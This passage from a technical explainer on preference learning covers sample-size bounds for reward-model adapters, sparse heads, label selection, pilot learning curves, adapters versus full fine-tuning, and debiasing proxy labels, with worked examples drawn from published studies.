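The bound is about 3 billion comparisons for an adapter with $D = 2$, and about $10^{35}$ for a learner with $D' = 10$ and no proxy data. In this calculation, the adapter's advantage comes entirely from its lower dimension. At equal dimension its bound is higher, because its proof uses 96 where the other uses 48. Because the exponents differ, halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the adapter's bound by about 16 at $D = 2$ and the other bound by about 4,000 at $D' = 10$.

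None of these figures is a practical estimate of how many preferences to collect. With a 4,096-dimensional embedding, the number given by Theorem 6 has more than 18,000 digits, whereas developers train usable reward models on tens of thousands of comparisons. The guarantee is also loose. If every candidate's loss on the labels is within 0.1 of its true loss, the policy with the lowest loss on the labels can still be 0.2 worse than the best one. That is a large difference, because a coin flip is only 0.37 worse than a perfect model when the expert picks the better answer 90% of the time.

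The flattened proxy from Zhu and colleagues' slides shows how loose Theorem 5's bound is, even in the best case. The proxy's code has one dimension, so the theorem gives about 660,000 comparisons. A developer who knows about the flattening only has to estimate the divisor of 5. If the true log-ratio between the two responses is 1.25 in every pair, about 370 comparisons are enough to estimate the divisor to within 10%. The theorem's figure is so much larger because it covers every adapter that changes slowly enough.

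The theorems also rely on an upper bound on a covering number, so they show only that a given number of labels is enough, not that a learner "needs" that many, as Zhu and colleagues write. A learner without proxy data might therefore succeed with far fewer than $10^{35}$ labels. In the worst case, the number of labels required for Lipschitz functions does grow exponentially with the dimension, but a real doctor's preferences are probably much simpler than the worst case.

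Theorem 5 also assumes that the first stage recovered the encoder, linear map and decoder exactly. Zhu and colleagues consider this reasonable when there are far more proxy labels than true ones. But the encoder may still contain errors, and the theorem has no term for them.

### Linear heads

The estimates are more useful when the adapter is a linear head. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) starts from the classical result that the best achievable squared error in the reward gaps is proportional to $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of weights and $n$ the number of labels. Doubling the number of weights therefore doubles the number of labels needed for the same error, rather than increasing it exponentially.

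For the Bradley-Terry model, the constant is about 4 when the choices are close to even and larger when they are lopsided, because a nearly certain choice reveals little about the size of the gap. An adapter with 8 weights and 200 labels has a squared error of about $4 \times 8/200 = 0.16$, so its estimated gaps are typically off by 0.4. If the expert prefers one answer 73% of the time, the adapter will usually predict between 65% and 80%. Halving the typical error to 0.2 takes 800 labels. A combination of three proxy scores would need 300 for the same accuracy.

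A new head on 4,096 features has more weights than there are expert labels. Without a penalty on those weights, it can usually fit all 200 labels exactly, whatever they are.

Yao and colleagues study a way to reduce the requirement without any proxy data. They assume that only $k$ of the $d$ weights differ from zero, as when a buyer comparing smartphones cares about price, camera and little else. The best achievable error is then proportional to

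$$\frac{k \log(d/k)}{n}$$

With 8 relevant features out of 4,096, $k\log(d/k)$ is about 50. The learner therefore needs roughly as many true preferences as it would to fit 50 weights instead of 4,096, even without knowing in advance which 8 features matter. If it did know, it would need only enough to fit 8 weights.

The estimator that provably reaches this rate requires searching every set of 8 features, which is impractical because there are about $2 \times 10^{24}$ sets. The practical substitute is an $\ell_1$ penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute weights to the loss and pushes most of them to exactly zero. Yao and colleagues prove that its error is of order $k\log d/n$ if the features of the compared pairs are not too strongly correlated, and of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ otherwise. With all constants set to 1, reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 670 labels in the first case and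 6,700 in the second. A head without the sparsity assumption needs 41,000 labels.

Whether 8 features are enough depends on the coordinates. If the expert cares about 8 things but the model spreads each over hundreds of features, the weights are not sparse. An adapter fitted to a proxy-trained representation doesn't have this problem, because rotating the features doesn't change their number. If the expert differs from the student doctors on only a few features, the developer can combine the two ideas by keeping the old head and putting the $\ell_1$ penalty on the deviation $\delta$.

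### Errors that true labels cannot remove

A small head only helps if the features are right. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also gives each user a personal head on shared features. A function $\psi$ produces the shared features by compressing a pretrained model's features into a much shorter list. Park and colleagues fit $\psi$ and all the heads together by maximum likelihood on everyone's comparisons. Every label helps determine $\psi$, but only a user's own labels help determine that user's head. A new user again needs only a new head.

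Park and colleagues assume that some $\psi$ in their model class reproduces every user's true reward exactly. An expert who was not among the original users may have a reward that the learned features cannot express, and the training data may have left errors in $\psi$. Let $h$ be the frozen features, $w^*$ the best head that unlimited true labels could give, $\hat w$ the head fitted to $n$ labels, and $r^\dagger$ the true reward. If "best" means lowest squared error, then

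$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat w\cdot\Delta h - \Delta r^\dagger)^2\big] = \mathbb E\big[(w^*\cdot\Delta h - \Delta r^\dagger)^2\big] + \mathbb E\big[((\hat w - w^*)\cdot\Delta h)^2\big]$$

There is no cross term, because whatever the best head fails to explain is uncorrelated with the features. The first term on the right is the representation error and the second is the head error. More true labels reduce the head error at the linear rate, but reducing the representation error takes better proxy data. Park and colleagues cite results by Tripuraneni and co-authors and by Du and co-authors showing that task diversity can make this much more efficient, at least for linear representations and squared loss.

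The split makes it possible to work out when the adapter stops being the better choice. The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose a head trained from scratch has 4,096 weights and no representation error, the adapter has 8 weights and a representation error of 0.05, and all constants are 1. The two error bounds are equal when

$$\frac{4096}{n} = 0.05 + \frac{8}{n}$$

which gives $n = 4088/0.05$, or about 82,000 labels. Below that, the adapter has the lower bound. The table adds a head trained from scratch with only 8 non-zero weights, using the best sparse rate.

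| True labels | Adapter | From scratch | From scratch, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.090 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.058 | 4.1 | 0.050 |
| 10,000 | 0.051 | 0.41 | 0.005 |
| 82,000 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.0006 |

The crossover is inversely proportional to the representation error, which the developer doesn't know in advance. If the error is 0.5, the head trained from scratch matches the adapter at about 8,000 labels. The crossover depends even more on which method the adapter is compared with. The sparse head matches the adapter at about 840 labels.

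The adapter's column is probably more useful for budgeting. The two errors are equal at 160 labels, and going from 1,000 labels to 10,000 reduces the total error only from 0.058 to 0.051. A developer with an adapter this small should stop buying expert labels after a few hundred and spend the rest of the money on improving the representation.

### Which pairs to label

These formulas depend only on the number of labels. But Yao and colleagues measure the error on the training pairs, and a model can do well on those and badly on others. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) find that how often a learned reward orders new pairs correctly depends on two properties of the data, margin and connectivity.

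The margin is the true difference in reward between two responses. If the estimate of this difference is off by less than the margin, it still orders the responses correctly. The share of pairs with an error above $k$ is at most the mean squared error divided by $k^2$. At 200 labels, the adapter's mean squared error is 0.09, so at most 9% of pairs have an error above 1, and nearly all pairs with a margin of 1 or more are ordered correctly. For pairs with a margin of 0.3, the bound is 100% and guarantees nothing.

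Connectivity measures how well the labelled pairs cover the differences that matter later. Take two candidate rewards $f$ and $g$, and let $M_P(f,g)$ be the average squared difference between the reward gaps they predict on the labelled pairs. Let $M_Q(f,g)$ be the same average on the test pairs. Up to a constant factor, connectivity as Pukdee and colleagues define it is the smallest possible ratio of the two:

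$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g} \frac{M_P(f,g)}{M_Q(f,g)}$$

If $\lambda$ is close to zero, two rewards can agree on nearly everything the expert judged but disagree on the test. In the three-feature example from the previous section, the expert compared only A with B and C with B, which left one direction undetermined, so $\lambda$ was zero. The error bound of Pukdee and colleagues is proportional to $1/\lambda$.

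An imbalance in the expert's pairs increases the number of labels needed even when $\lambda$ is not zero. Suppose 90% of the pairs differ only in correctness and 10% only in clarity, while the test has equal numbers of both. The developer then needs about 2.8 times as many labels as with an even split, because so few of the labeled pairs concern clarity.

Pukdee and colleagues also trained linear heads on frozen Llama 3.1 features, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, and tested them all on UltraFeedback.

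| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity ($\times 10^{-4}$) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

With the same number of labels, accuracy differed by 8 points across the four datasets. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to margin and connectivity together, since SHP has the best connectivity and UltraFeedback has the largest margins. Four datasets are too few to confirm that, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of the connectivity. The datasets also differ in who judged the responses and by what standard, which alone could explain much of the gap.

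Having the expert choose the best of $N$ responses, then pairing that response with one of the others, can give larger margins. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* that the margins grow roughly in proportion to $N$, but connectivity can shrink exponentially because more of the pairs involve one of the very best responses. They recommend a large $N$ when labels are scarce and a small one when labels are plentiful. In their test with a linear head on a frozen 8-billion-parameter model, 2,048 pairs with $N = 16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N = 2$.

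That saves three quarters of the pairs, but not necessarily three quarters of the expert's work. Pukdee and colleagues write that a tournament finds the best of $N$ responses in at most $\lceil\log_2 N\rceil$ comparisons, or 4 for $N = 16$, but this is the number of rounds. A knockout tournament among 16 responses has 15 matches, so 2,048 pairs would take about 31,000 comparisons. In the experiment, a reward model did the judging, so the comparisons took up nobody's time. A doctor who can pick the best of 16 short answers at a glance may still save effort, but one who has to compare them two at a time would do better to keep all 15 results as training data.

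Best-of-$N$ data also change the reward the model learns. If no single response is very likely, the learned gap between two responses is about $(N-1)\log(F/F')$, where $F$ and $F'$ are their percentiles among all sampled responses. For responses at the 90th and 50th percentiles, the gap is 0.6 with $N = 2$ and 8.8 with $N = 16$. Both gaps give the correct ranking, which is enough for a reward model used only to rank responses. But a policy adapter fitted with DPO would become far more extreme than the expert unless the developer raised $\beta$.

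Another choice is which responses to sample. Pukdee and colleagues find that the margin between two responses grows with the share of sampled responses that fall between them in quality. On a safety dataset, adding more low-scoring responses improved accuracy, while adding more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. For medical advice, this suggests sampling many mediocre answers, since they fall between harmful and good ones.

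For a linear adapter, the developer can check coverage before paying the expert, because coverage depends on the features and not on the labels. They can generate 2,000 candidate pairs, compute the feature differences, and choose the 200 pairs that maximise the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. The candidates should come from realistic prompts, since this rule favours extreme pairs.

Collecting the labels in rounds can also help. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) compares learners that use only responses from the starting policy with a version of DPO that draws new responses from the current policy for each batch. To reach an error of $\epsilon$, any learner limited to the starting policy's responses needs a number of labels proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ in the worst case, while this version of DPO needs a number proportional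 to $\ln(1/\epsilon)$. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, these factors are 10,000 and 4.6. However, the result requires every batch to be larger than a threshold that depends on how well the starting policy covers good responses, and 200 labels may not fill one such batch.

### Reading the budget off a pilot

The constants are unknown, so the developer has to measure them, usually with a learning curve, which shows how the error on held-out labels falls as the number of training labels grows.

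1. Collect a pilot set, for instance 200 expert comparisons on realistic prompts.
2. Hold out a fifth of the prompts. Fit the adapter to random subsets of 40, 80 and 160 of the remaining comparisons, choosing the penalty anew each time.
3. Repeat this with many different splits and average the held-out loss at each size. The loss is a better measure than accuracy because it also registers small improvements.
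4. Fit the curve

$$\text{loss}(n) = a + \frac{b}{n}$$

The constant $a$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited labels. It combines the expert's inconsistency with the representation error. The term $b/n$ is the head error. For a linear head with $d$ weights and no penalty, $b$ should in theory be about $d/2$.

Suppose an adapter with 8 weights has a loss of 0.55 with 40 labels, 0.50 with 80 and 0.475 with 160. These losses fit the curve $0.45 + 4/n$, as the theory predicts. The developer needs $4/0.01 = 400$ labels to come within 0.01 of the floor of 0.45, and 800 labels to come within 0.005. An excess loss of 0.01 means a typical error of about 0.28 in the reward gaps, so where the expert chooses an answer 73% of the time, the adapter would typically predict between 67% and 78%.

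Real pilots are noisier than this. The loss on a single comparison has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so an average over 200 comparisons has a standard error of about 0.035, which is larger than the drop in loss from 80 labels to 160. Evaluating all the fits on the same held-out comparisons cancels part of this noise in the differences between their losses, but not in the estimate of $a$. A pilot of this size can therefore show whether the loss is still falling steeply, but it can't estimate the floor precisely.

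The curve may also have a different shape. Pukdee and colleagues trained a small neural network in a synthetic experiment. The error in the learned reward was 0.242 with 128 comparisons and 0.245 with 512, then fell to 0.191 with 2,048 and 0.102 with 32,768. A developer who had stopped at 512 would have concluded that more comparisons were useless. The later decline was also slower than the linear rate predicts. Increasing the number of comparisons from 2,048 to 32,768 reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.5 instead of 16.

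Buying labels in batches is therefore safer than extrapolating far. On the curve above, doubling the pilot from 200 to 400 labels should lower the loss by 0.01, which is too small to detect with 40 held-out comparisons, so part of each new batch should go into a growing validation set. If several batches bring no improvement, the adapter has probably reached its lowest achievable loss. To test whether the expert's inconsistency or the representation is responsible, the developer can have the expert judge 100 of the pairs again. If the expert repeats the earlier choice on 90% of them but the adapter predicts only 70%, most of the remaining error lies in the model, and more labels for the same adapter won't remove it.

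## Choosing between an adapter, full fine-tuning and training from scratch

With 200 comparisons from the experienced doctor, a small adapter is the natural choice, because 200 labels are too few to fit many more parameters. With 2,000 or 20,000 the choice is harder, because errors in the frozen features begin to limit the adapter. In the previous section's illustrative calculation, training from scratch caught up with the adapter somewhere between 840 and 82,000 labels, so experiments are needed to narrow that range.

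The options also differ in the time, memory and storage they need. Fitting a linear head to saved features takes seconds. Full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model with the usual Adam optimiser takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or roughly 130 GB, not counting activations. A low-rank update with 84 million parameters needs the 16 GB of frozen weights plus about 1.3 GB. It saves less time than memory, because each training step still runs through the whole model. Training from scratch takes as much time and memory per step as full fine-tuning. Storage matters for a developer with many objectives, because 20 fully fine-tuned copies take up about 320 GB, while 20 such adapters take up less than 4 GB.

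### Full fine-tuning on a few hundred labels

In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) compared full fine-tuning with a low-rank update on a robot reward model, which scores movements instead of text. They first trained the model on an ordinary task, such as closing a drawer, and then adapted it to a new style, such as keeping the arm on the right while doing so. A scripted judge supplied the new comparisons. It added the task reward to the style reward, so the true objective includes the old one. The judge gave the wrong answer about 10% of the time.

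The low-rank method freezes a network with three hidden layers of 256 units and adds a rank-16 update to each. For a 256 by 256 matrix, the update is an eighth of the size of the matrix. There were three alternatives:

- Full fine-tuning updates the whole reward model on the new comparisons.
- Co-training does the same but mixes in the comparisons from the original task.
- SURF, an earlier method, creates extra training data by labelling pairs on which the model is already confident and by cropping the movements.

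Marta and colleagues trained a new policy with each adapted reward model and measured its return separately on the old task and the new style. The table shows average returns over five runs, with the old task before the slash and the new style after it. Higher is better for both.

| Task | New labels | Low-rank update | SURF | Co-training | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 200 | 3,576 / −94 | 3,506 / −126 | 2,432 / −29 | 2,971 / −18 |
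| Close a drawer | 400 | 4,622 / −3.9 | 4,203 / −1.0 | 3,663 / −3.0 | 3,412 / −10.7 |
| Press a button | 200 | 1,044 / −13 | 738 / −21 | 1,035 / −4.9 | 210 / −22 |
| Press a button | 400 | 1,825 / −4.4 | 1,941 / −13.4 | 1,638 / −11.9 | 1,290 / −7.4 |
| Press a button behind a wall | 200 | 1,134 / −14 | 1,258 / −16 | 952 / −6.6 | 393 / −18 |
| Press a button behind a wall | 400 | 1,645 / −13.4 | 1,585 / −8.7 | 1,392 / −6.1 | 727 / −4.9 |
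| Walker | 50 | 482 / 633 | 577 / 775 | 561 / 826 | 328 / 722 |
| Walker | 100 | 686 / 917 | 632 / 856 | 622 / 916 | 333 / 864 |
| Cheetah | 20 | 429 / −92 | 226 / −49 | 294 / −116 | 210 / −56 |
| Cheetah | 50 | 450 / −41 | 450 / −38 | 386 / −25 | 319 / −45 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 166 / 861 | 146 / 863 | 123 / 860 | 99 / 806 |
| Quadruped | 100 | 191 / 870 | 187 / 873 | 131 / 867 | 118 / 844 |

The walker, cheetah and quadruped are simulated bodies that have to move forward, and their new style is to hold the body or head high. In the other tasks, the style score penalizes moving the arm to the left.

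Full fine-tuning scored lowest on the old task in 11 of the 12 rows, and lower than the low-rank update in all 12. Marta and colleagues call this catastrophic reward forgetting. In the drawer task, the fully fine-tuned model gave a high reward to only a narrow range of movements. A robot trained on it learned to avoid the left side but might push the table instead of the drawer. Forgetting can also ruin the new style, because a robot that never reaches the button has little chance to press it in the preferred way.

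The low-rank update did less well on the new style. It beat full fine-tuning in eight rows, three of the six tasks with the smaller number of labels and five with the larger, but had the best score of all four methods in only two rows. Many of these differences are within the variation between runs. Marta and colleagues also report that the sum of the two scores was 19% higher on average with the low-rank update, but in the drawer and button tasks this sum barely reflects style, because the old task's returns are in the hundreds or thousands.

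Two results suggest that the low-rank constraint protected the old task. On the drawer task, the low-rank model's reward function stayed closest to the original. Its distance was 0.216, compared with 0.327 for full fine-tuning, on a measure that ignores changes that don't affect the best policy. And when Marta and colleagues added SURF's extra data to the low-rank update, its old-task score rose in every row and its style score rose in ten. However, all the reward models used the same learning rate, so full fine-tuning with smaller steps or early stopping might have caused less forgetting.

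Marta and colleagues then transferred policies to real robots. After 100 comparisons, a four-legged robot had to follow a person while staying on one side. It got within half a metre of the target position in 13 of 20 trials with the low-rank update, 15 with SURF and 2 with full fine-tuning. It nearly hit the person in 2, 8 and 4 trials respectively. After 200 comparisons, a robot arm had to close a drawer slowly. It pushed the drawer 2.58 cm with the low-rank update, 1.40 cm with SURF and 0.05 cm with full fine-tuning, and moved slowest with the low-rank update. No method closed the drawer completely.

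The experiment did not include a reward model trained from scratch on the new labels. Such a model would probably have failed at the drawer and button tasks, where the original reward models had needed 5,000 to 20,000 comparisons. The outcome is less obvious for the walking tasks, where the original models had needed only 500. The experiment also did not test a new head on fixed features, since the low-rank update it tested changes the features too.

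### Full fine-tuning on a few thousand labels

With more labels, full fine-tuning does much better. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) gives an early example. It added a stage called preference model pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict public judgements, such as votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit, before training continues on a smaller set of human preferences. The votes are proxy preferences, since a popular answer is not always helpful. The extra stage reduced the number of human labels the model needed.

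Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, extend this idea with a first stage that needs no preferences. Their reward model reads a prompt with two responses and predicts the letter of the better one. It starts as a Llama model with 3 or 8 billion parameters. In the first stage, it learns to write both responses given the prompt, using up to 400,000 unlabelled pairs. It then learns to predict preferences on general data. Finally, Wang and colleagues adapt it to a specific task with 1,000 to 10,000 labels.

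With 3,000 labels for summarisation, the adapted model predicted 75.6% of choices, compared with 77.8% for a model trained on all 92,000 labels. For judging which response is less harmful, the full dataset has 42,000 labels, and Wang and colleagues again conclude that 1,000 to 3,000 are enough for a good reward model.

On both tasks, GRAM beat a Llama model trained on the task labels alone, which is training from scratch in the sense used here. It also beat six general reward models adapted in the same way as GRAM. These six either scored each response or predicted a letter, and some had frozen parameters or a form of regularisation.

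Wang and colleagues do not state which parameters they updated during adaptation. They give a learning rate and a number of passes through the data, and they mention freezing only for the baselines with freezing in their names, so they almost certainly updated the whole model. If so, their result is evidence for starting from a model trained on other data, but not for freezing that model. They also did not test whether the adapted model was still good at its general task.

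Another of their experiments separates the effect of the unlabelled data. Each model in the table had 5,000 summarisation labels.

| Earlier training | Accuracy on summarisation |
|---|---|
| None beyond the base language model | 56.5% |
| 100,000 unlabelled pairs, none about summarisation | 67.4% |
| 100,000 unlabelled general pairs, some about summarisation | 71.6% |
| 100,000 unlabelled pairs of summaries | 74.7% |

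Much of the gain therefore came without any proxy preferences. The model also adapted about as well when Wang and colleagues skipped the training on general preferences. For the medical example, this suggests a cheap first step of generating many pairs of answers to realistic patient messages and training the model to reproduce them, before buying thousands of labels from student doctors. The labels should then be judged by whether they improve on this baseline.

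### Fitting the head before the features

Full fine-tuning can damage pretrained features even when it improves accuracy on the training task. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared full fine-tuning of image classifiers with training a new linear head on frozen features. On average, full fine-tuning was 2 percentage points more accurate on images like those in training, but 7 points less accurate across ten tests with images that differed from them.

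The gradient from the section on representations, which moves a response's features along the head's weights, explains how the damage happens. In the three-feature example, the proxy's weights for correctness, clarity and length are $(1,1,2)$, and the proxy gives the expert's choice of a short, correct answer over a long, wrong one a probability of only 27%. If the features could move freely, one training step of size 1 would add

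$$0.73 \times (1,1,2) = (0.73,\ 0.73,\ 1.46)$$

to those of the short answer. The model would now represent it as long, because the old head rewards length. Since all prompts share the same body, their features change as well, and not necessarily in a useful way. On prompts unlike the expert's, the features may hardly move while the head has changed, so the two no longer fit together.

As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues propose fitting the head first and then fine-tuning the whole model. With the expert's weights, $(3,1,0)$, the prediction is already 95%, so the same step would add only $(0.14, 0.05, 0)$. In their tests, this two-step procedure was 1 point better than ordinary full fine-tuning on familiar images and 10 points better on unfamiliar ones.

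The evidence on reward models is less clear. In one comparison, Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on general preferences, either with its body frozen or with all parameters free. At 8 billion parameters, freezing lowered accuracy on familiar data from 69.3% to 66.6% but raised it on RewardBench, a benchmark with unfamiliar data, from 74.1% to 74.9%, which resembles the pattern in images. At 3 billion parameters, freezing lowered accuracy on both, from 68.3% to 63.0% on familiar data and from 72.8% to 70.5% on RewardBench. The frozen features came from general language training, so they may have been too weak for the task.

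Fitting the head first is still a sensible default for a developer with a few thousand expert labels. It takes very little compute and produces a frozen-feature model to use as a baseline. If updating the features afterwards doesn't improve accuracy on held-out expert labels, the developer can keep the baseline.

### Whether the old objective survives

A developer who considers the student doctors' preferences wrong has no reason to preserve them. But a proxy-trained model may also have learned something worth keeping, such as refusing dangerous requests. With an adapter on a frozen model, switching the adapter off restores the old model exactly, though this does not show how well the model serves the old objective while the adapter is on.

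Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) measured this for policies in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on one objective and then another, using the same 84-million-parameter low-rank adapter for both. They tested both orders for pairs of objectives from four public datasets. The margin in the table is the average gap in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected responses, relative to the base model. Accuracy is the share of response pairs with a positive gap, so the base model scores 50%.

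| Dataset | Order of training | Old objective's margin, before → after the new training | Sum of separate effects | Old objective's accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | harmless, then helpful | 0.93 → 0.71 | 0.56 | 67.0% → 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | helpful, then harmless | 0.73 → 0.23 | 0.22 | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | verbose, then coherent | 4.05 → 3.78 | 3.69 | 86.1% → 80.1% |
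| HelpSteer2 | coherent, then verbose | 0.93 → 0.72 | 0.92 | 66.0% → 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | harmless, then helpful | 14.07 → 16.93 | 15.39 | 95.6% → 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | helpful, then harmless | 0.62 → 1.23 | 1.38 | 67.3% → 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | follows instructions, then honest | 8.20 → 15.11 | 14.35 | 85.1% → 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | honest, then follows instructions | 5.33 → 13.11 | 12.80 | 82.4% → 84.1% |

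Accuracy on the old objective fell in five cases and rose in three. Bhandari and colleagues attribute the differences to how compatible the objectives are, how strong their signals are and what order they are trained in.

Adding the separate effects of the two training stages explains most of the changes in margin. The second stage used the model from the first as its reference policy, so the ideal result has the sum of the two rewards (see the section on adapters). Training on helpfulness alone changed the harmlessness margin on HH-RLHF by −0.36. Adding this to the 0.93 from harmlessness training predicts 0.56, compared with an actual value of 0.71. The table's fourth column gives the same calculation for each case, based on the published single-stage results. These predictions have the correct direction for nearly every change.

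A developer can estimate in advance how much the two objectives conflict by training one adapter on each, measuring its effect on the other objective's comparisons, and adding the results. The proxy-trained policy is the right reference for the second stage if the goal is to preserve both objectives, because the rewards add up.

Margins alone can mislead, though. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness training doubled the average helpfulness margin but lowered helpfulness accuracy by 10 points, so large gains on some pairs must have outweighed losses on many others. On HH-RLHF, when the model was trained on helpfulness first, only 39% of the helpfulness pairs improved after harmlessness training, and the largest losses were on pairs where the model had been most confident.

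Bhandari and colleagues also looked for direct conflict between the objectives by comparing their gradients. The cosine between them was between −0.007 and +0.028, which they interpret as little evidence of conflict. But in 84 million dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.0001. A value of −0.007 may therefore reflect a real conflict, and even a slight one can add up over hundreds of steps.

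These experiments did not include full fine-tuning, so they can't show whether low-rank adapters protect old preferences better than full fine-tuning does. The robot experiments suggest that they do when labels are scarce. Developers who still have the old comparisons can also co-train, which means mixing those comparisons into the new training data. In the robot experiments, co-training scored higher on the old task than full fine-tuning in 11 of 12 cases, but lower than the low-rank update in 11 of 12.

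### Correcting the proxy's bias directly

Sometimes the proxy is nearly right and the developer can estimate its error directly. *Predicting with Proxies* (Bastani, 2018) gives an example from the travel site Expedia. Clicks on hotels are a plentiful proxy for bookings, but people click on expensive hotels they would never book. The best linear predictors of clicks and bookings have almost the same weights, except on price.

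Let $\beta$ be the weights for the true outcome, $\tilde\beta$ those for the proxy outcome and $\delta = \beta - \tilde\beta$ the bias. Bastani assumes that only $s$ of the $d$ entries of $\delta$ differ from zero. Her estimator has two steps:

1. Estimate $\tilde\beta$ by ordinary least squares on the proxy data.
2. Fit the true data while penalising every departure from the first estimate, $\hat\beta_{\text{proxy}}$:

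$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_\beta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - x_i\cdot\beta)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta - \hat\beta_{\text{proxy}}\rVert_1$$

This is the penalty suggested in the previous section for a reward model's head, and it leaves most weights at the proxy's values. The second step needs only the proxy's weights, not its data, so a small hospital could adapt a diabetes risk score from a larger one without access to the larger hospital's patient records.

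The guarantee assumes bounded true weights and enough proxy data to determine every proxy weight. It also requires that the true data can separate the features with biased weights from the others. The table gives the sum of the absolute errors in the weights for $n$ true and $N$ proxy labels, omitting constants, logarithms and noise levels.

| Method | Error | Type of bound |
|---|---|---|
| True data only | $d/\sqrt n$ | At least |
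| Proxy data only | $\lVert\delta\rVert_1 + d/\sqrt N$ | At least |
| Averaging the two models, or pooling the data with weights | The smaller of the two above | At least |
| Two-step estimator | The larger of $s/\sqrt n$ and $sd/\sqrt N$ | At most |

Averaging and weighted pooling are at most a constant factor better than using only the better of the two datasets. Suppose there are 20 features, and the student doctors' weights are each off by 1 on two of them. With 200 expert labels and 10,000 student labels, the formulas give estimation errors of 1.4 for the expert's data alone, 2.2 for the students' data alone and 0.4 for the two-step estimator.

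In this example, the student term, $2 \times 20/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.4$, limits the two-step estimator, since the expert term is only 0.14. More expert labels would therefore not improve the guarantee, but increasing the student labels to 80,000 would reduce the student term to 0.14 as well. With 4,096 features and eight wrong weights, the student term is 328, so the guarantee is useless for a typical reward-model head trained on 10,000 comparisons.

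Bastani extends the method to generalised linear models, which include logistic regression, so the two-step estimator can also fit a Bradley-Terry reward to feature differences. The estimator works best with features that have a fixed meaning, such as price or length, because a bias is less likely to be sparse in a learned representation.

#### Debiasing the loss

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, correct the training loss instead of the weights. Their proxy is a language model that judges pairs of responses. Let $z$ be the expert's label for a pair, $\hat z$ the proxy's label, and $\ell$ the DPO loss. Debiased DPO minimises

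$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{proxy pairs}} \ell(\pi;\hat z_j)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{expert pairs}} w_i\big[\ell(\pi;\hat z_i)-\ell(\pi;z_i)\big]$$

The first sum is the ordinary loss on the proxy's labels. The second estimates how much those labels distort that loss, using pairs that both the proxy and the expert have judged. The weight $w_i$ matters only if the two sets of responses come from different models, in which case it is the ratio of the two models' probabilities of generating that pair.

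The same correction works for a simple percentage. In the first section's example, the student doctors choose the blood test over painkillers 20% of the time and the expert 90%. If the students also judge the expert's pairs, the debiased estimate is $20\% - (20\% - 90\%) = 90\%$, whereas pooling gave 21%. The method does not assume that the proxy groups prompts correctly or has useful features, so the expert's labels still correct the loss if the student doctors overlook the difference between morning and evening headaches.

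Debiasing adds noise. With 200 expert labels and 10,000 student labels, the debiased estimate of 90% has a standard error of 3.6 points if the students and the expert choose independently. The expert's labels alone give a standard error of 2.1 points, so in this case the developer would do better to ignore the student labels.

Xia and colleagues give a bound on the reward that the learned policy loses compared with the best one. Apart from constants and errors in the weights $w_i$, it is

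$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}}$$

where $v$ measures the complexity of the set of possible policies and $\nu$ is the rate at which the proxy and the expert disagree. They conclude that a proxy that rarely disagrees makes each expert label go further. The bound assumes that some policy in the set expresses the expert's true reward, that rewards are bounded and that no relevant response has a vanishing probability.

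How small $\nu$ must be depends on how well the adapter could predict the expert's choices without the proxy. In ordinary DPO, the noise from each expert label grows with the squared prediction error, $(z-p)^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. In debiased DPO, it grows with $(z-\hat z)^2$, which is 1 when the expert and proxy labels differ and 0 when they agree. Suppose the expert prefers the better answer 80% of the time and the adapter predicts this correctly. The average squared error is then 0.16, so the proxy helps only if it disagrees with the expert on fewer than roughly 16% of pairs. Another doctor with the same preferences would disagree on 32%, because both choose partly at random. Debiasing therefore helps when the proxy can predict something about the expert's choice that the adapter cannot express.

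Debiased DPO also needs a policy that cannot change its answers freely. When the two labels for a pair differ, the term in brackets equals the policy's implicit reward gap, up to sign. The total loss can then keep falling without limit as the policy widens that gap. A small adapter can't easily do this without worsening its predictions elsewhere, but a large policy may need early stopping.

In the test on film reviews, Xia and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model to write positive text. They used labels from GPT-4o mini as the expert labels. They created the proxy data by flipping 40% of these labels at random, then restored the correct labels on a fifth of the pairs.

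| Training | Average positivity | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.466 | – |
| DPO on all available labels | 0.885 | 83.9% |
| Debiased DPO | 0.975 | 93.3% |
| DPO with every label correct | 0.988 | 96.1% |

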